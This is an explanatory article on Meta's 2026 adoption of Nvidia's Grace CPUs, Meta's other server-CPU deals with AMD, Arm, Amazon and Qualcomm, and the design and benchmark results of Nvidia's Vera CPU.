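Some news coverage dropped the qualifier "large-scale". CNBC described Meta as the first to deploy Grace as a standalone chip in its data centres, though it also reported Nvidia's narrower claim. SiliconANGLE attributed the broader claim to Nvidia. According to the subheading of Bonifield's story, Nvidia was starting to sell CPUs for standalone use "for the first time". The Decoder reported that Nvidia changed its sales strategy in January 2026 to offer its CPUs separately, with the cloud company CoreWeave as the first named customer. That may be when Nvidia began to seek large orders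 for standalone CPUs, but the supercomputing centres had bought theirs well before then.

The companies did not define "large-scale", but Meta could easily have exceeded the earlier systems. Isambard 3 and its slightly larger counterpart in Barcelona have 792 Grace servers between them, while 1% of the servers that run Meta's front-end code would be more than 5,000. If The Register was right that Meta was running Grace-only systems at scale, the claim in the press release is probably true. Axios made a claim that does not depend on the size of the deployment, calling Meta the first big technology company to commit to buying standalone CPUs from Nvidia.

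### Share prices and first reactions

CNBC reported that Nvidia's and Meta's shares rose in extended trading on the evening of the announcement, while AMD's fell by about 4%. AMD's daily price fell 1.8%, from $202.80 on 17 February to $199.18 on the 18th, and recovered to $202.29 a day later, according to Options Analysis Suite's *AMD Options History* (2026). The stock had lost 17% in a single day earlier that month, so the 1.8% drop is weak evidence of how much investors cared about Grace. Investors were also reacting to the whole deal, and AMD competes with Nvidia in GPUs as well as CPUs.

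On 24 February, AMD announced an agreement with Meta for up to 6 gigawatts of GPUs. RTÉ reported that Meta also planned to buy AMD CPUs, including one customized for its needs. AMD's shares closed nearly 9% higher that day, according to Fortune (2026), and ended above their price before the Nvidia announcement.

Intel's shares fell 1.6% on 19 February. Oninvest's *'Intel killer'* linked the fall to comments by Richard Windsor, an independent analyst who runs Radio Free Mobile. Windsor called the deal "devastating news" for Intel and expected it to lead to the decline of x86. He argued that Arm server chips had often failed because they could not run data centres' existing software, and that Meta's decision showed this obstacle was disappearing.

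Windsor was probably right about the obstacle, at least for companies that can recompile their own software. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft had already shown this with their own Arm processors, so Meta's decision was further evidence of an existing trend. Intel's main difficulty at the time was a shortage of chips rather than customers. It had given a weak forecast in January because it could not make enough chips to meet demand, so it could lose an order without immediately losing revenue. The greater danger was that customers who moved to Arm would not return once Intel had chips to sell.

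The analyst Patrick Moorhead told Reuters that Nvidia probably publicized the deal to show that it had kept a large business with Meta and was making progress with its CPUs. Meta was developing its own AI chips and talking to Google about using Google's, and a November report of those talks had sent Nvidia's shares down by about 4%. This gave Nvidia a reason to publicize the deal even though the arrangement for Grace was already at least partly in place.

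Meta's reasons were less clear. Bajarin told the Financial Times, as quoted by Axios, that "the most interesting thing in this announcement" was why Meta was deploying Nvidia's CPUs at scale.

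## Why Meta bought Grace, and what other processors it ordered

Meta has not publicly explained why it chose Grace. In February it named better performance per watt as a benefit of Nvidia's technology in general, and nearly every other explanation comes from analysts. XPU.pub offered four guesses, and other analysts cited AI agents.

| Possible reason | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Lower power use | Nvidia, about Grace; Meta, about Nvidia's technology in general |
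| A shortage of x86 server CPUs | XPU.pub |
| Goodwill with Nvidia while GPUs were scarce | XPU.pub |
| A first step onto Arm before a custom chip | XPU.pub |
| Preparation for Vera | XPU.pub |
| Growing demand for CPUs from AI agents | Burke; Ben Bajarin of Creative Strategies |

Several of these explanations could be true together. For example, Meta could have picked Grace for its efficiency and then ordered more of it because other CPUs were hard to get.

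### Lower power use

Power efficiency is the reason with the best evidence. In Meta's own tests, Grace, a 72-core Arm chip, needed only about half as much power as x86 for large-scale data analysis. If that work takes 100 megawatts on x86 servers, switching would free 48 megawatts for GPUs. That would be nearly 5% of the power of Prometheus, one of the two largest data centres Meta is building, which SiliconANGLE lists at 1 gigawatt.

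Meta chose the 72-core chip mainly for its performance per watt, so if that chip was Grace, efficiency was the original reason for the purchase. Meta also had few other Arm chips to choose from in 2023, because the other hyperscalers did not sell theirs and Arm did not yet make any.

The case is weaker for Meta's servers as a whole. In October 2025, Arm announced that Meta's ranking and recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that users see, would run faster and use less power on Arm's Neoverse cores than on x86. For Meta's infrastructure in general, Arm promised only "performance-per-watt parity". It most likely meant parity with x86, although it did not say so. That would fit Meta's tests, in which the 72-core chip roughly matched x86 on website code.

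### The server CPU shortage

Intel and AMD were struggling to meet demand for server CPUs in early 2026. The Reuters story *Intel, AMD notify customers in China of lengthy waits for CPUs*, published by RTÉ, reported that Intel had warned Chinese customers of waits of up to six months. Intel was rationing its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons in China, where its server prices had generally risen by more than 10%. The wait for some AMD products was eight to ten weeks.

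Intel told Reuters that AI had created strong demand for "traditional compute". It expected its stock of chips to be lowest in the first quarter and supply to improve from the second. AMD said it had increased its supply and was confident it could meet demand worldwide. But Burke wrote that both companies had confirmed they were effectively sold out of server processors with many cores. Both accounts of AMD's supply could be true if it had promised its whole output in advance and could still deliver to the customers who had booked it.

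The shortage had several causes, according to RTÉ. Too many of the chips Intel made were faulty. AMD depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which was prioritizing AI chips. Memory prices were rising, so customers in China bought CPUs early to lock in cheaper memory to go with them. AI agents added to the demand.

XPU.pub suggested that Grace could make up for server processors that Meta had ordered but not yet received. Nvidia could make Grace using its own share of TSMC's production, and the module includes memory, so Meta would not have to obtain it separately. But TSMC's capacity was limited for everyone, and Nvidia still had to buy the memory.

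The evidence on delivery times is also a poor guide to how long Meta waited. It concerns China, and Intel's longest waits were for older Xeons. A company that buys CPUs in Meta's quantities, under long-term contracts, may have waited much less.

Timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. Meta began designing its Arm server in 2023 and was probably running Grace-only servers before the February announcement. Moving software to a new instruction set would also be a strange response to a wait of eight to ten weeks. The shortage therefore probably does not explain why Meta started using Grace, but it could explain why Meta bought more. Checking this would require Meta's Grace order numbers from before and after supplies tightened, which neither company has disclosed.

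### Goodwill with Nvidia

Meta may have bought Grace to get more of Nvidia's GPUs, which were scarce in early 2026. XPU.pub pointed out that buying more products from a chip supplier is an old way to get a larger share of a scarce one. Meta also needed more GPUs than it had planned because of problems with its own AI chips. It had hoped to introduce a version of MTIA for training models in 2026, but the Financial Times, as cited by SiliconANGLE, reported "technical challenges" with the new chips. If Meta bought Grace to secure GPUs, the processor only had to be good enough to use, not better than an x86 chip.

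Neither company has said this, but they would be unlikely to announce it if it were true. The main evidence is that Meta committed to Grace in the same deal that covered millions of GPUs.

There are two reasons to doubt that Meta bought Grace to gain Nvidia's goodwill. Meta was already spending roughly $24 billion a year with Nvidia, so only a very large CPU order would have made it a noticeably more important customer. And a week after the announcement, Meta agreed to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, which was unlikely to please Nvidia. The AMD deal does suggest that Meta wanted more GPUs than Nvidia could or would supply, so it did have a reason to seek Nvidia's goodwill, but whether this influenced the purchase of Grace is unknown.

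### Moving Meta's software to Arm

XPU.pub also suggested that Meta might be following the other hyperscalers onto Arm, using Grace as a first step before committing to its own chip. Designing a server CPU takes years and a lot of money. A company can first run its software on a chip it can buy to find out what works on Arm before it spends that money.

Meta had been preparing its software. In a partnership announced in October 2025, Arm and Meta tuned PyTorch, a framework for building and running AI models, and FBGEMM (Facebook General Matrix Multiplication), a library of routines that multiply grids of numbers quickly. Many of Meta's AI systems use both. The companies also worked on compilers and contributed their improvements to the open-source versions of the software.

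Part of this work was replacing x86 vector instructions with Arm ones, according to Briefly. The x86 code used AVX2, which handles 256 bits per instruction (eight 32-bit numbers), and AVX-512, which handles 512 bits (sixteen). Grace's vector units are 128 bits wide, so each handles four 32-bit numbers at a time.

Take a routine that multiplies two lists of 1,003 numbers pair by pair and adds up the results, which is the basic step in multiplying matrices. To move it from AVX-512 to Arm, a programmer has to deal with at least four things:

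1. **The size of each step.** The x86 version processes 16 pairs at a time. With Arm's NEON instructions, each step covers only 4, so the programmer has to rewrite the loop.
2. **Keeping the units busy.** Grace has four vector units per core, but an addition cannot start until the previous addition to the same running total has finished. The programmer therefore keeps several separate totals and combines them at the end. The best number of totals differs from chip to chip.
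3. **The leftovers.** After 62 steps of 16, the x86 version has 11 pairs left. It can process them in one more step with a mask, which makes the processor ignore the 5 unused positions. The NEON version has 3 pairs left after 250 steps and no such masks, so it needs separate code for them. Grace also supports SVE, a newer Arm family that does have masks.
4. **Checking the answer.** A processor rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The tests have to accept those differences and still catch real mistakes.

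A library like FBGEMM needs such routines for several number formats and matrix sizes. Writing them is slow, specialized work, but programs that call the library then benefit without being changed. This is probably why so few of the changes Google made in moving to Arm involved vector instructions. Arm reported "measurable gains" from its work with Meta but gave no numbers.

The new code also runs on Arm chips from other companies, so by adapting its software, Meta made Grace easier to adopt and to replace later.

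XPU.pub was right that Meta was heading towards its own Arm CPU, but probably wrong about the order of events. In October 2025, according to Briefly, Meta said its work with Arm would focus on chips it already used rather than on a custom CPU. Five months later, the two companies presented a CPU they had developed together. *Arm enters the chip making business* dates Meta's part in the project to 2023, when Meta also began designing its Arm server.

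That article is a weak source, but the chip's schedule supports an early start. Arm (2026) said that the first systems with the new CPU were available in March, five weeks after the Grace announcement, so Meta must have committed to the project long before then. Grace may well have given Meta practice at running Arm servers, but Meta did not wait for the results before deciding to develop another Arm CPU.

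### Preparing for Vera

Another possibility is that Meta mainly wanted Vera and bought Grace to prepare for it. The two chips use the same instruction set, so programs compiled for Grace should also run on Vera, and most fixes for one will also work on the other. Some evidence supports this. The February press release mentioned joint work on Vera, and Meta had already tried the chip. In a release about Vera, NVIDIA lists Meta, Alibaba and CoreWeave among the companies working with it to deploy the chip.

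However, Meta would not need many Grace servers to prepare for Vera. It could have tested its programs on a few hundred of them, or on the Grace chips in its GPU racks. A large deployment makes sense only if Grace is worth running for its own sake, so preparing for Vera was probably a side benefit.

### Demand from AI agents

Burke makes the fullest case for agents and extends it beyond those of Manus. Burke expects the number of CPUs needed per GPU to keep rising as agents take on longer tasks, until operators have to install racks of CPUs beside their GPU clusters. Burke also argues that hyperscalers will accept high CPU prices, because a slow launch of their agents would cost them more.

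The argument is a plausible account of where demand is going, but it does not fit Ian Buck's description of how customers use Grace. In July 2026, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Nvidia, that customers had deployed standalone Grace in large numbers for "non-agentic workloads".

Meta has since given agents as a reason for ordering CPUs, but the CPUs were Amazon's.

### AMD's EPYC

In the four months after the Grace announcement, Meta made CPU agreements with four other suppliers. It will own most of these chips and rent Amazon's.

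| CPU | Announced in 2026 | Size disclosed | Purpose | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Grace | 17 February | None | Production applications | Purchase |
| AMD EPYC | 24 February | None for new chips | General infrastructure and racks of AMD GPUs | Purchase |
| Arm AGI CPU | 24 March | None | Meta's apps and AI systems | Purchase; Meta helped develop it |
| Amazon Graviton | 24 April | Tens of millions of cores | AI agents and other work | Rental |
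| Qualcomm Dragonfly C1000 | June | None | Meta's next generation of servers | Supply agreement; production from late 2028 |

Meta's agreement with AMD covers GPUs, but it also made Meta a lead customer for the next two generations of EPYC processors, Venice and its successor Verano, which AMD is optimizing for particular kinds of work. According to AMD (2026), Venice would also go into Meta's first gigawatt of AMD GPU racks, with shipments starting in the second half of 2026. Some of the new EPYC chips will therefore support GPUs, as Grace chips do in an NVL72 rack. AMD did not say how many would go into ordinary servers.

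AMD mentioned "millions" of EPYC CPUs, but these were chips that Meta had already deployed over several generations, not a new order. *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta* (Lilly, 2026), an October article on AMD's plan to invest in Meta, repeats the number and also describes the chips as already installed.

By July, Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of standalone Grace servers to all its customers combined. If each had one or two chips, the total was under two million. Meta alone very probably has more EPYC chips than that, although it acquired them over many years.

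The agreement also gives Meta a financial interest in AMD. Meta received the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, or as much as 10% of the company, in a deal that *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion* (Chapman, 2026) valued at up to $100 billion. Meta earns the right in stages as AMD ships GPUs, and AMD's share price also has to reach certain levels. Buying EPYC chips for ordinary servers earns Meta no shares, so its commitment to Venice and Verano is somewhat better evidence that it wants the CPUs themselves.

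### Arm's AGI CPU

A month later, Meta became the lead customer for the first chip that Arm sold under its own name. The Arm AGI CPU is a general-purpose server processor, although "AGI" usually stands for artificial general intelligence. It has up to 136 Neoverse V3 cores, which are a newer design than Grace's V2 cores, and is rated at 300 watts. TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process.

This chip competes more directly with Grace than any other Meta has ordered. Like Grace, it runs one thread per core, and Arm gives its memory bandwidth as 6 GB/s per core, about the same as outside testers measured on Grace. It has nearly twice as many cores per chip. Meta wants it for general-purpose computing as well as AI, and plans to use it alongside MTIA (Meta, 2026). Meta said in the announcement that its data centres were "outgrowing the abilities of traditional CPUs".

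Meta helped develop the chip, but its other customers include OpenAI, Cloudflare and SAP, so it is a merchant processor, unlike Amazon's Graviton or Google's Axion. Meta also planned to publish its circuit-board and rack designs for the chip through the Open Compute Project, where companies share hardware designs, so it evidently intends to build its own servers around the chip.

Arm estimates that its new chips deliver more than twice the performance per rack of x86 systems. An air-cooled rack can hold 60 of the chips, with a total of 8,160 cores and a combined rating of 18 kilowatts. Performance per rack is a different measure from performance per watt. If an x86 rack did half the work on half the power, the two would be equally efficient, and the Arm rack would save only space.

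The agreement could make it harder for Nvidia to sell Meta Vera-only servers. Arm says that it and Meta are "committed" to working together on several generations of the chip, while the February press release mentioned only the "potential" for a large deployment of Vera.

### Amazon's Graviton

Meta's agreement with Amazon is the only one with a published quantity. Amazon said the deployment would start with "tens of millions" of Graviton cores and could grow. Bloomberg's *Meta Inks Deal to Use Amazon’s Graviton Processors for AI* (2026) reported that Meta would rent "hundreds of thousands" of chips over several years, for billions of dollars.

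The newest version, Graviton5, has 192 cores, so the two figures are easy to compare:

number of chips = number of cores ÷ 192

If all the chips are Graviton5, 20 million cores, the least that "tens of millions" can mean, would be about 104,000 chips, and 100 million cores would be about 521,000. "Hundreds of thousands" of chips means at least 200,000, which would require at least 38 million cores. Both descriptions are therefore accurate only for a deal of roughly 200,000 to 520,000 chips. If Meta is also renting older Graviton chips with fewer cores, the deal could reach 200,000 chips with fewer total cores. At 96 cores per chip, for instance, 20 million cores would be about 208,000 chips.

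Meta's rented Amazon CPUs are comparable in core count to Nvidia's entire business in standalone Grace servers up to July. With 72 or 144 cores each, 200,000 Grace servers would have 14 to 29 million cores, and 500,000 would have 36 to 72 million. The comparison is rough because the cores differ in speed, but Meta's rented Amazon CPUs may well outnumber its Nvidia ones.

Agents feature much more clearly in the Graviton deal than in the Grace deal. Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, said in Amazon's announcement that Graviton would let the company run "the CPU-intensive workloads behind agentic AI". Amazon's examples include generating code, searching and coordinating tasks with many steps. The code example is a stretch, since large models normally generate code on GPUs or other AI chips. Amazon also said the chips would do other work for Meta.

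Renting helps a company short of both chips and power. The servers are in Amazon's data centres and use Amazon's electricity, so Meta does not have to build anything to house them. It can also run its own virtual machines on them. But Meta pays for Amazon's profit as well as the hardware, and owns none of the servers when the contract ends.

### One supplier among several

In June, Meta also ordered processors from Qualcomm. Hartware's *Qualcomm and Meta Announce Strategic Multi-Generation Agreement on Data Center CPUs* (2026), an extract from the press release, says that Meta plans to use the Dragonfly C1000 in its next generation of servers. Production starts in the second half of 2028. The shortage of early 2026 cannot be the main reason for an order that far ahead, especially as Intel expected its supply to improve within months.

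Meta says it buys so widely because it does not want to depend on a few suppliers. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said of the AMD agreement that Meta was diversifying its computing, and Janardhan called diversification "a strategic imperative" when announcing the Amazon agreement.

Meta had long used a single type of server for its work outside AI, which made it easy to move programs between machines. With several types, engineers have to test programs on each, and one type can stand idle while another is overloaded. Meta presumably accepts these drawbacks because it needs more CPUs than one supplier can provide, or because competition gets it better prices. Having software that runs on both x86 and Arm gives it more bargaining power with suppliers.

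Meta chose Grace for some of its work, but within weeks it also committed to future chips from AMD and Arm that could do much of the same work. Meta has therefore not chosen Nvidia's CPUs over everyone else's, and Nvidia will have to compete for each new order.

Nvidia got a further commitment from Meta in October. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares*, reported that Meta would expand its use of Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs. As in February, this could refer entirely to racks that contain both, so it does not establish that Meta will buy Vera-only servers. Nvidia's summary of the agreement focuses on improving how Meta trains and runs Muse, its family of AI models.

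As part of the agreement, Nvidia planned to buy $3 billion of Meta's shares and AMD another $1 billion. Deutscher describes these purchases as part of a share sale of up to $95 billion. Nvidia's purchase is about an eighth of what Meta was probably already spending with it each year. Because suppliers are investing in Meta, and Meta holds rights to AMD shares, Meta's orders no longer simply reflect its judgment of whose chips are best.

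As part of the October agreement, Meta and Nvidia will explore ways to collaborate on OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running AI agents in sandboxes. Sandboxes run on CPUs, so any collaboration could eventually create work for Vera-only servers.

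## Vera: design, tests and first customers in 2026

Nvidia sells Vera both alongside Rubin GPUs and in servers without GPUs, and it markets the GPU-free servers mainly for running AI agents' sandboxes. It launched the chip in March 2026 and published a detailed white paper on the design in July. Vera keeps Grace's general plan of closely connected Arm cores with low-power memory, but Nvidia changed almost every number, as ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU* shows:

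| | Grace | Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Core design | Arm Neoverse V2 | Nvidia Olympus |
| Cores | 72 | 88 |
| Threads | 72 | 176 |
| Largest cache in each core | 1 MB | 2 MB |
| Cache shared by all cores | 114 MB | 164 MB |
| Vector units per core | Four of 128 bits | Six of 128 bits |
| Maximum memory | 480 GB | 1.5 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | Up to 512 GB/s | Up to 1.2 TB/s |
| NVLink-C2C | 900 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
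| Rated power | 250 W | 250–450 W |

### The Olympus core

Nvidia built Grace with a finished Arm core that other chipmakers could also license. For Vera, it licensed only Arm's instruction set and designed the core itself. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU in Detail* points out that this costs much less in royalties and gives Nvidia a core that its competitors cannot buy.

Olympus can decode ten instructions per clock cycle, compared with six for Grace's core and Intel's Granite Rapids core, and eight for the Zen 5 core in AMD's Turin chips. Decoding turns an instruction's binary code into steps that the core can carry out. A wide decoder helps only if the core can keep it supplied with instructions and does not spend most of its time waiting for data. Much of the Olympus design deals with those two problems.

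Programs such as compilers and Python interpreters constantly jump between pieces of code depending on the data, which makes it hard for a core to find the next instructions. The core predicts where each jump will lead and starts running the code there, but has to discard that work if the prediction was wrong. Olympus can follow two jumps per cycle, and Nvidia says its "neural" predictor is more accurate on difficult patterns.

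Olympus also reduces waiting by predicting data. When a program repeatedly reads a setting that rarely changes, most cores wait for the value to arrive from memory before doing any calculation that depends on it. Olympus can calculate with the previous value and check the prediction when the data arrives. Its graph prefetcher helps when one piece of data contains the address of the next, as in a network of linked records. It tries to fetch the next record before the program needs it.

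Some of these ideas are older than Nvidia's marketing suggests. Cozma and Lam (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose*, trace AMD's use of a neural branch predictor back to 2012. They also describe a prefetcher similar to Vera's in Intel's Granite Rapids, although ServeTheHome had thought neither Intel nor AMD had one. They are very probably right, because they cite Intel's own programming manual. They add that Nvidia's version may handle more complicated chains of addresses. Guessing data is rarer, though Apple's cores do it and AMD has used a limited form.

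The extra vector units should reduce one of Grace's main weaknesses. If each unit does as much per cycle as one of Grace's, Vera's 88 cores at 3.3 gigahertz could reach about 7 trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared with 3.9 trillion for Grace. That would still be less than the theoretical peak of AMD's 96-core Genoa chip, which is two generations older than AMD's newest.

### How two threads share a core

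Each Olympus core can run two threads, as most x86 server cores can. On x86 the two threads compete for the same parts of the core, so the speed of one depends on what the other is doing.

Nvidia's "spatial" multithreading gives each thread its own share of the core. Each core has eight units for whole-number arithmetic, six for vectors and four for moving data to and from memory, and these even numbers make the units easy to divide. If an operator put two agents' sandboxes on one Vera core and one started compiling a large program, the other would keep its share of the core, whereas on an x86 core it could slow considerably. The two sandboxes would still compete for memory bandwidth and the shared cache.

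The drawback is that a thread's share may go unused while the thread waits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* could not determine whether a busy thread can borrow from an idle one. Operators can avoid the problem by running one demanding thread per core. NVIDIA also describes using the second thread only for minor jobs, such as logging and timers, so that they do not interrupt the main thread.

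Nvidia exaggerated how different Vera's multithreading is from x86's. A diagram in its white paper shows two x86 threads taking turns at every stage of the core. Cozma and Lam explain that threads usually take turns only at the early stages, such as decoding. The execution units can work on instructions from both threads in the same cycle.

### Memory and dies

Vera's memory comes on eight replaceable modules of a new type called SOCAMM2. Each module is 128 bits wide, so together they move 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes, per transfer. With the same formula as for Grace:

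128 bytes × 9,600 million transfers per second = 1,229 GB/s, or about 1.2 TB/s

This memory bandwidth is 2.25 times Grace's theoretical peak. Most of the increase comes from doubling the width of the memory interface, since the memory makes only about an eighth more transfers per second. The bandwidth per core is 14 GB/s.

The modules also remove two of Grace's limitations. Operators can replace failed memory without discarding the processor, and they can install 256 GB to 1.5 TB. At the maximum, each core has about 17 GB, compared with under 7 GB on the largest version of Grace. Nvidia has given several figures for the memory's power use, from 30 to 50 watts.

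Vera has all 88 cores on one die, with separate dies for its memory controllers and outside connections. That makes it more divided than Grace, which has everything on a single die. Nvidia contrasts Vera's single core die with x86 chips. AMD and Intel split the cores themselves, over as many as 16 dies in EPYC and three in Xeon.

As in Grace, keeping the cores together makes communication between them more even. In Nvidia's measurements, two AMD cores in the same cluster could exchange data slightly faster than two Vera cores, but AMD cores in different clusters communicated much more slowly. The software company Redpanda found something similar in early tests. According to ServeTheHome, Vera was behind when only a few cores communicated but well ahead by 64. ServeTheHome called the tests "NVIDIA-blessed" and far from comprehensive.

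A single compute die also makes the chip simpler to program. On many large x86 servers, some memory is closer to some cores than to others, and programmers get the best speed by running each program near its data. Each Vera chip appears to the operating system as one region in which all cores have equal access to memory. Nvidia's white paper portrays x86 servers as divided into 32 such regions, but Cozma and Lam note that operators can configure that number.

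The drawback is that Vera has fewer cores than AMD's processors, because all of its cores have to fit on one piece of silicon and Nvidia has used the space for large, fast ones. Ian Buck told Tom's Hardware that this choice "will come at the cost of the legacy workload", by which he probably meant ordinary cloud software that benefits from many cores.

### Nvidia's SPEC results

The July white paper included results from SPEC CPU 2026, an industry benchmark made up of real programs. Nvidia ran the integer part, which includes compilers, a Python interpreter, a database and a chess program. Each thread runs its own copy of a program, and the score reflects how much work the whole machine completes.

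Nvidia tested a machine with two Veras and one with two AMD EPYC 9755s, which are 128-core Turin chips. It compiled the programs for both with the GCC 15.2 compiler. Nvidia got the scores by running the programs, but SPEC's rules require it to call them estimates because the Vera machine was a pre-production system.

| | Two Veras | Two EPYC 9755s | Vera relative to EPYC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 925 | 898 | 1.03 times |
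| Cores | 176 | 256 | 0.69 times |
| Score per core | 5.26 | 3.51 | 1.50 times |

Vera's lead is 50% per core but only 3% for the whole machine because the EPYC machine has more cores. Suppose a job takes 60 seconds on one core of the fully loaded EPYC machine and 40 seconds on a Vera core. With one job per core, the EPYC machine finishes 256 jobs every 60 seconds, or 4.27 a second. The Vera machine finishes 176 every 40 seconds, or 4.4 a second.

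The two machines are nearly equal for a company that processes its logs overnight, because it cares about the number of jobs per second. The 20 seconds saved on each job matter more when users are waiting for an agent to test some code. Nvidia emphasizes speed per core because agents usually work through their steps one after another, and many agents share a machine.

How much a faster CPU speeds up an agent depends on how much of the agent's time goes to CPU work. In the Amazon training runs described earlier, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their time waiting for the AI model. A core 1.5 times as fast would shorten the remaining 9–26% by a third, so the whole task would finish only 3–9% sooner. The gain would be larger where CPU work holds up everything else, as it sometimes did when Amazon tested finished code.

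Nvidia has sometimes left out the words "per core". It claimed "up to 1.8x faster per-core performance" on agents' work in a post about the first Vera deliveries (NVIDIA, 2026), but "up to 1.8x faster task completion compared with x86 CPUs" in an August press release (NVIDIA, 2026). A reader could easily take the second claim to mean that a whole Vera chip does 1.8 times as much work, but the SPEC scores contradict this. The "agentic" results in the white paper come from four SPEC programs rather than from complete agents.

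### The choice of opponent

The EPYC 9755 was a convenient chip for Nvidia to compare with Vera. It balances core count against speed, so some AMD chips are faster per core and others do more total work. AMD's faster models reach 5.0 gigahertz, compared with 4.1 for the 9755, and its largest Turin chips have 192 cores. In ServeTheHome's search of published SPEC results, two-chip EPYC 9755 machines scored above 1,000 with AMD's compiler, and machines with AMD's denser Turin chips scored above 1,200. Vera's score of 925 is 23% below 1,200.

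Nvidia used the same compiler on both machines, which gives a fairer comparison of the hardware. But a buyer who can use AMD's compiler would get better performance from EPYC than Nvidia measured, and one who wants the most work from each server would probably not choose the 9755.

Nvidia published no results for SPEC's floating-point programs, which mostly do scientific calculations. Tom's Hardware found this strange because many of these programs depend on memory bandwidth, Vera's greatest strength. The magazine suggested that Nvidia was focusing on agents and would expect customers to run scientific calculations on GPUs.

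Another of Nvidia's tests may matter more to Meta, which stores huge networks such as the links between friends. The test ran PageRank, which Google first used to rank web pages and which follows the links in a large network. Vera ran it up to 29.3 times as fast on 32 cores as on one, compared with a little over 10 times for the EPYC machine. Nobody outside Nvidia appears to have repeated this test on Meta's kind of data.

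### Phoronix's tests

In May, before the white paper, Michael Larabel of Phoronix spent a day testing an early Vera machine at Nvidia's headquarters. Nvidia decided which programs he could run and did not let him monitor power or clock speed. On average, Vera was 1.10 times as fast as AMD's EPYC 9575F, 1.55 times as fast as Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P and 1.63 times as fast as Grace.

The result against the 9575F is the most revealing because that chip's 64 cores are among AMD's fastest. If every program had used all the cores, Vera's 10% lead would mean that each of its cores did only 0.8 times as much work as an AMD core. If every program had used just one core, the figure would be 1.1. A Vera core was therefore roughly as fast as one of AMD's best on these programs, well short of the 1.5 times that Nvidia got by choosing the 9755 for its comparison.

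Nvidia's summary of the tests mentions the 10% lead but gives more space to the comparison with a 128-core x86 chip. Nvidia reported that Vera compiled the Linux kernel twice as fast per core as that chip. Because Vera has fewer cores, it was only about 1.4 times as fast overall.

Phoronix tested Vera again in October, this time on scientific programs and with power measurements. ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026) reported the set-up and the main results:

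| Machine | Cores | Memory type | Peak clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Nvidia Veras | 176 | LPDDR5X-9600 | 3.2–3.3 GHz |
| Two AMD EPYC 9575Fs | 128 | DDR5-6400 | 5.0 GHz |
| Two AMD EPYC 9755s | 256 | DDR5-6400 | 4.3 GHz |
| Two Intel Xeon 6980Ps | 256 | MRDIMM-8800 | 3.9 GHz |

Vera was the fastest overall, despite its low clock speed. It did best on programs that need a lot of memory bandwidth, including OpenFOAM, which had also suited Grace, and WRF, a weather model. The Vera machine's theoretical memory bandwidth is 2.5 TB/s, compared with 1.7 TB/s for the Intel machine and 1.2 TB/s for the AMD ones. These results partly make up for the missing floating-point scores, though the chips could rank differently on scientific programs that need little memory bandwidth.

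The two Veras drew 842 watts on average, about the same as the two EPYC 9755s and slightly less than the two 9575Fs. The Xeons drew nearly a kilowatt. Vera was therefore more efficient than all three on these programs. But it used about as much power as the AMD chips, so it would have had to be about twice as fast as them to support Nvidia's repeated claim that it is twice as efficient as x86 processors.

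The power readings may not cover the same parts on each machine. The Veras peaked at 1,044 watts, above their combined rating of 900, so their readings may include memory. If the x86 readings covered only the processors, Vera's real advantage would be larger than it looks.

### Tom's Hardware and AMD's Venice

In October, Tom's Hardware ran its own tests of a Vera server against Intel's Granite Rapids and AMD's Turin. Its article *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center* reported that Vera was the fastest at running Python and had "unmatched" memory bandwidth. Roach (2026), in *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*, described Vera's lead in bandwidth over a server with two Xeon 6 chips as massive. That agrees with the specifications, since two Veras have a theoretical peak bandwidth about 1.45 times that of two Xeons with the memory that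 Phoronix used.

Python matters because AI models often write it to do calculations. Still, running Python is only part of an agent's work, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that there was no standard test of a CPU's performance on complete agent tasks. It also doubted that Nvidia had designed Vera for agents, since the surge in demand was only about six months old and a chip takes years to develop. Nvidia more likely designed a fast general-purpose core to support its GPUs and then found a growing market for it.

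By then AMD had a newer design than Turin. Its sixth-generation EPYC chips, called Venice, have up to 256 cores. AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026) lists up to 16 memory channels for them, running at up to 12,800 million transfers a second. That gives 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, a third more than Vera, but only 6.4 GB/s per core on the 256-core model.

AMD claims that its 256-core Venice chip is more than twice as fast as Vera and that a 96-core model is 20% faster per core, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD shares first official benchmarks for EPYC 'Venice' CPUs, targets Nvidia*. The claims suggest that AMD can beat Vera on either overall speed or speed per core, but with different chips. The 256-core model has 2.9 times as many cores as Vera, so if it is slightly over twice as fast, each core does only about 70% as much as one of Vera's.

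These figures come from AMD, a competitor of Nvidia, just as the comparison with Turin came from Nvidia. AMD's separate comparison of whole racks, each limited to 100 kilowatts, is even weaker evidence. AMD calls the results projections and bases them on published scores, its own tests and other companies' tests.

### From launch to first customers

At the March launch, Nvidia presented a rack with 256 Veras and no GPUs. It said the rack could run more than 22,500 separate environments at full speed. The rack has 22,528 cores, so Nvidia was evidently counting one environment per core. Operators could run many more agents if most of the agents were waiting for an AI model at any given moment, as Amazon's were, but some would slow down whenever too many needed the CPU at once.

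In May, Buck personally delivered the first Vera servers to three AI companies and Oracle. Larger plans and new buyers followed:

| Customer | What Nvidia or the customer disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Received their first Vera servers in May |
| SpaceXAI | Received its first server in May; announced in August that it would deploy Vera for agents |
| Oracle | Plans hundreds of thousands of Veras, starting in 2026; cloud service generally available in October |
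| Amazon Web Services | Received its first server in August; working with Nvidia to offer Vera |
| DKRZ, a German climate-computing centre | Chose Vera for its HLRE-5 supercomputer, as Nvidia announced in November |
| Meta | Working with Nvidia to deploy Vera, as Nvidia announced in March; no quantity or date |

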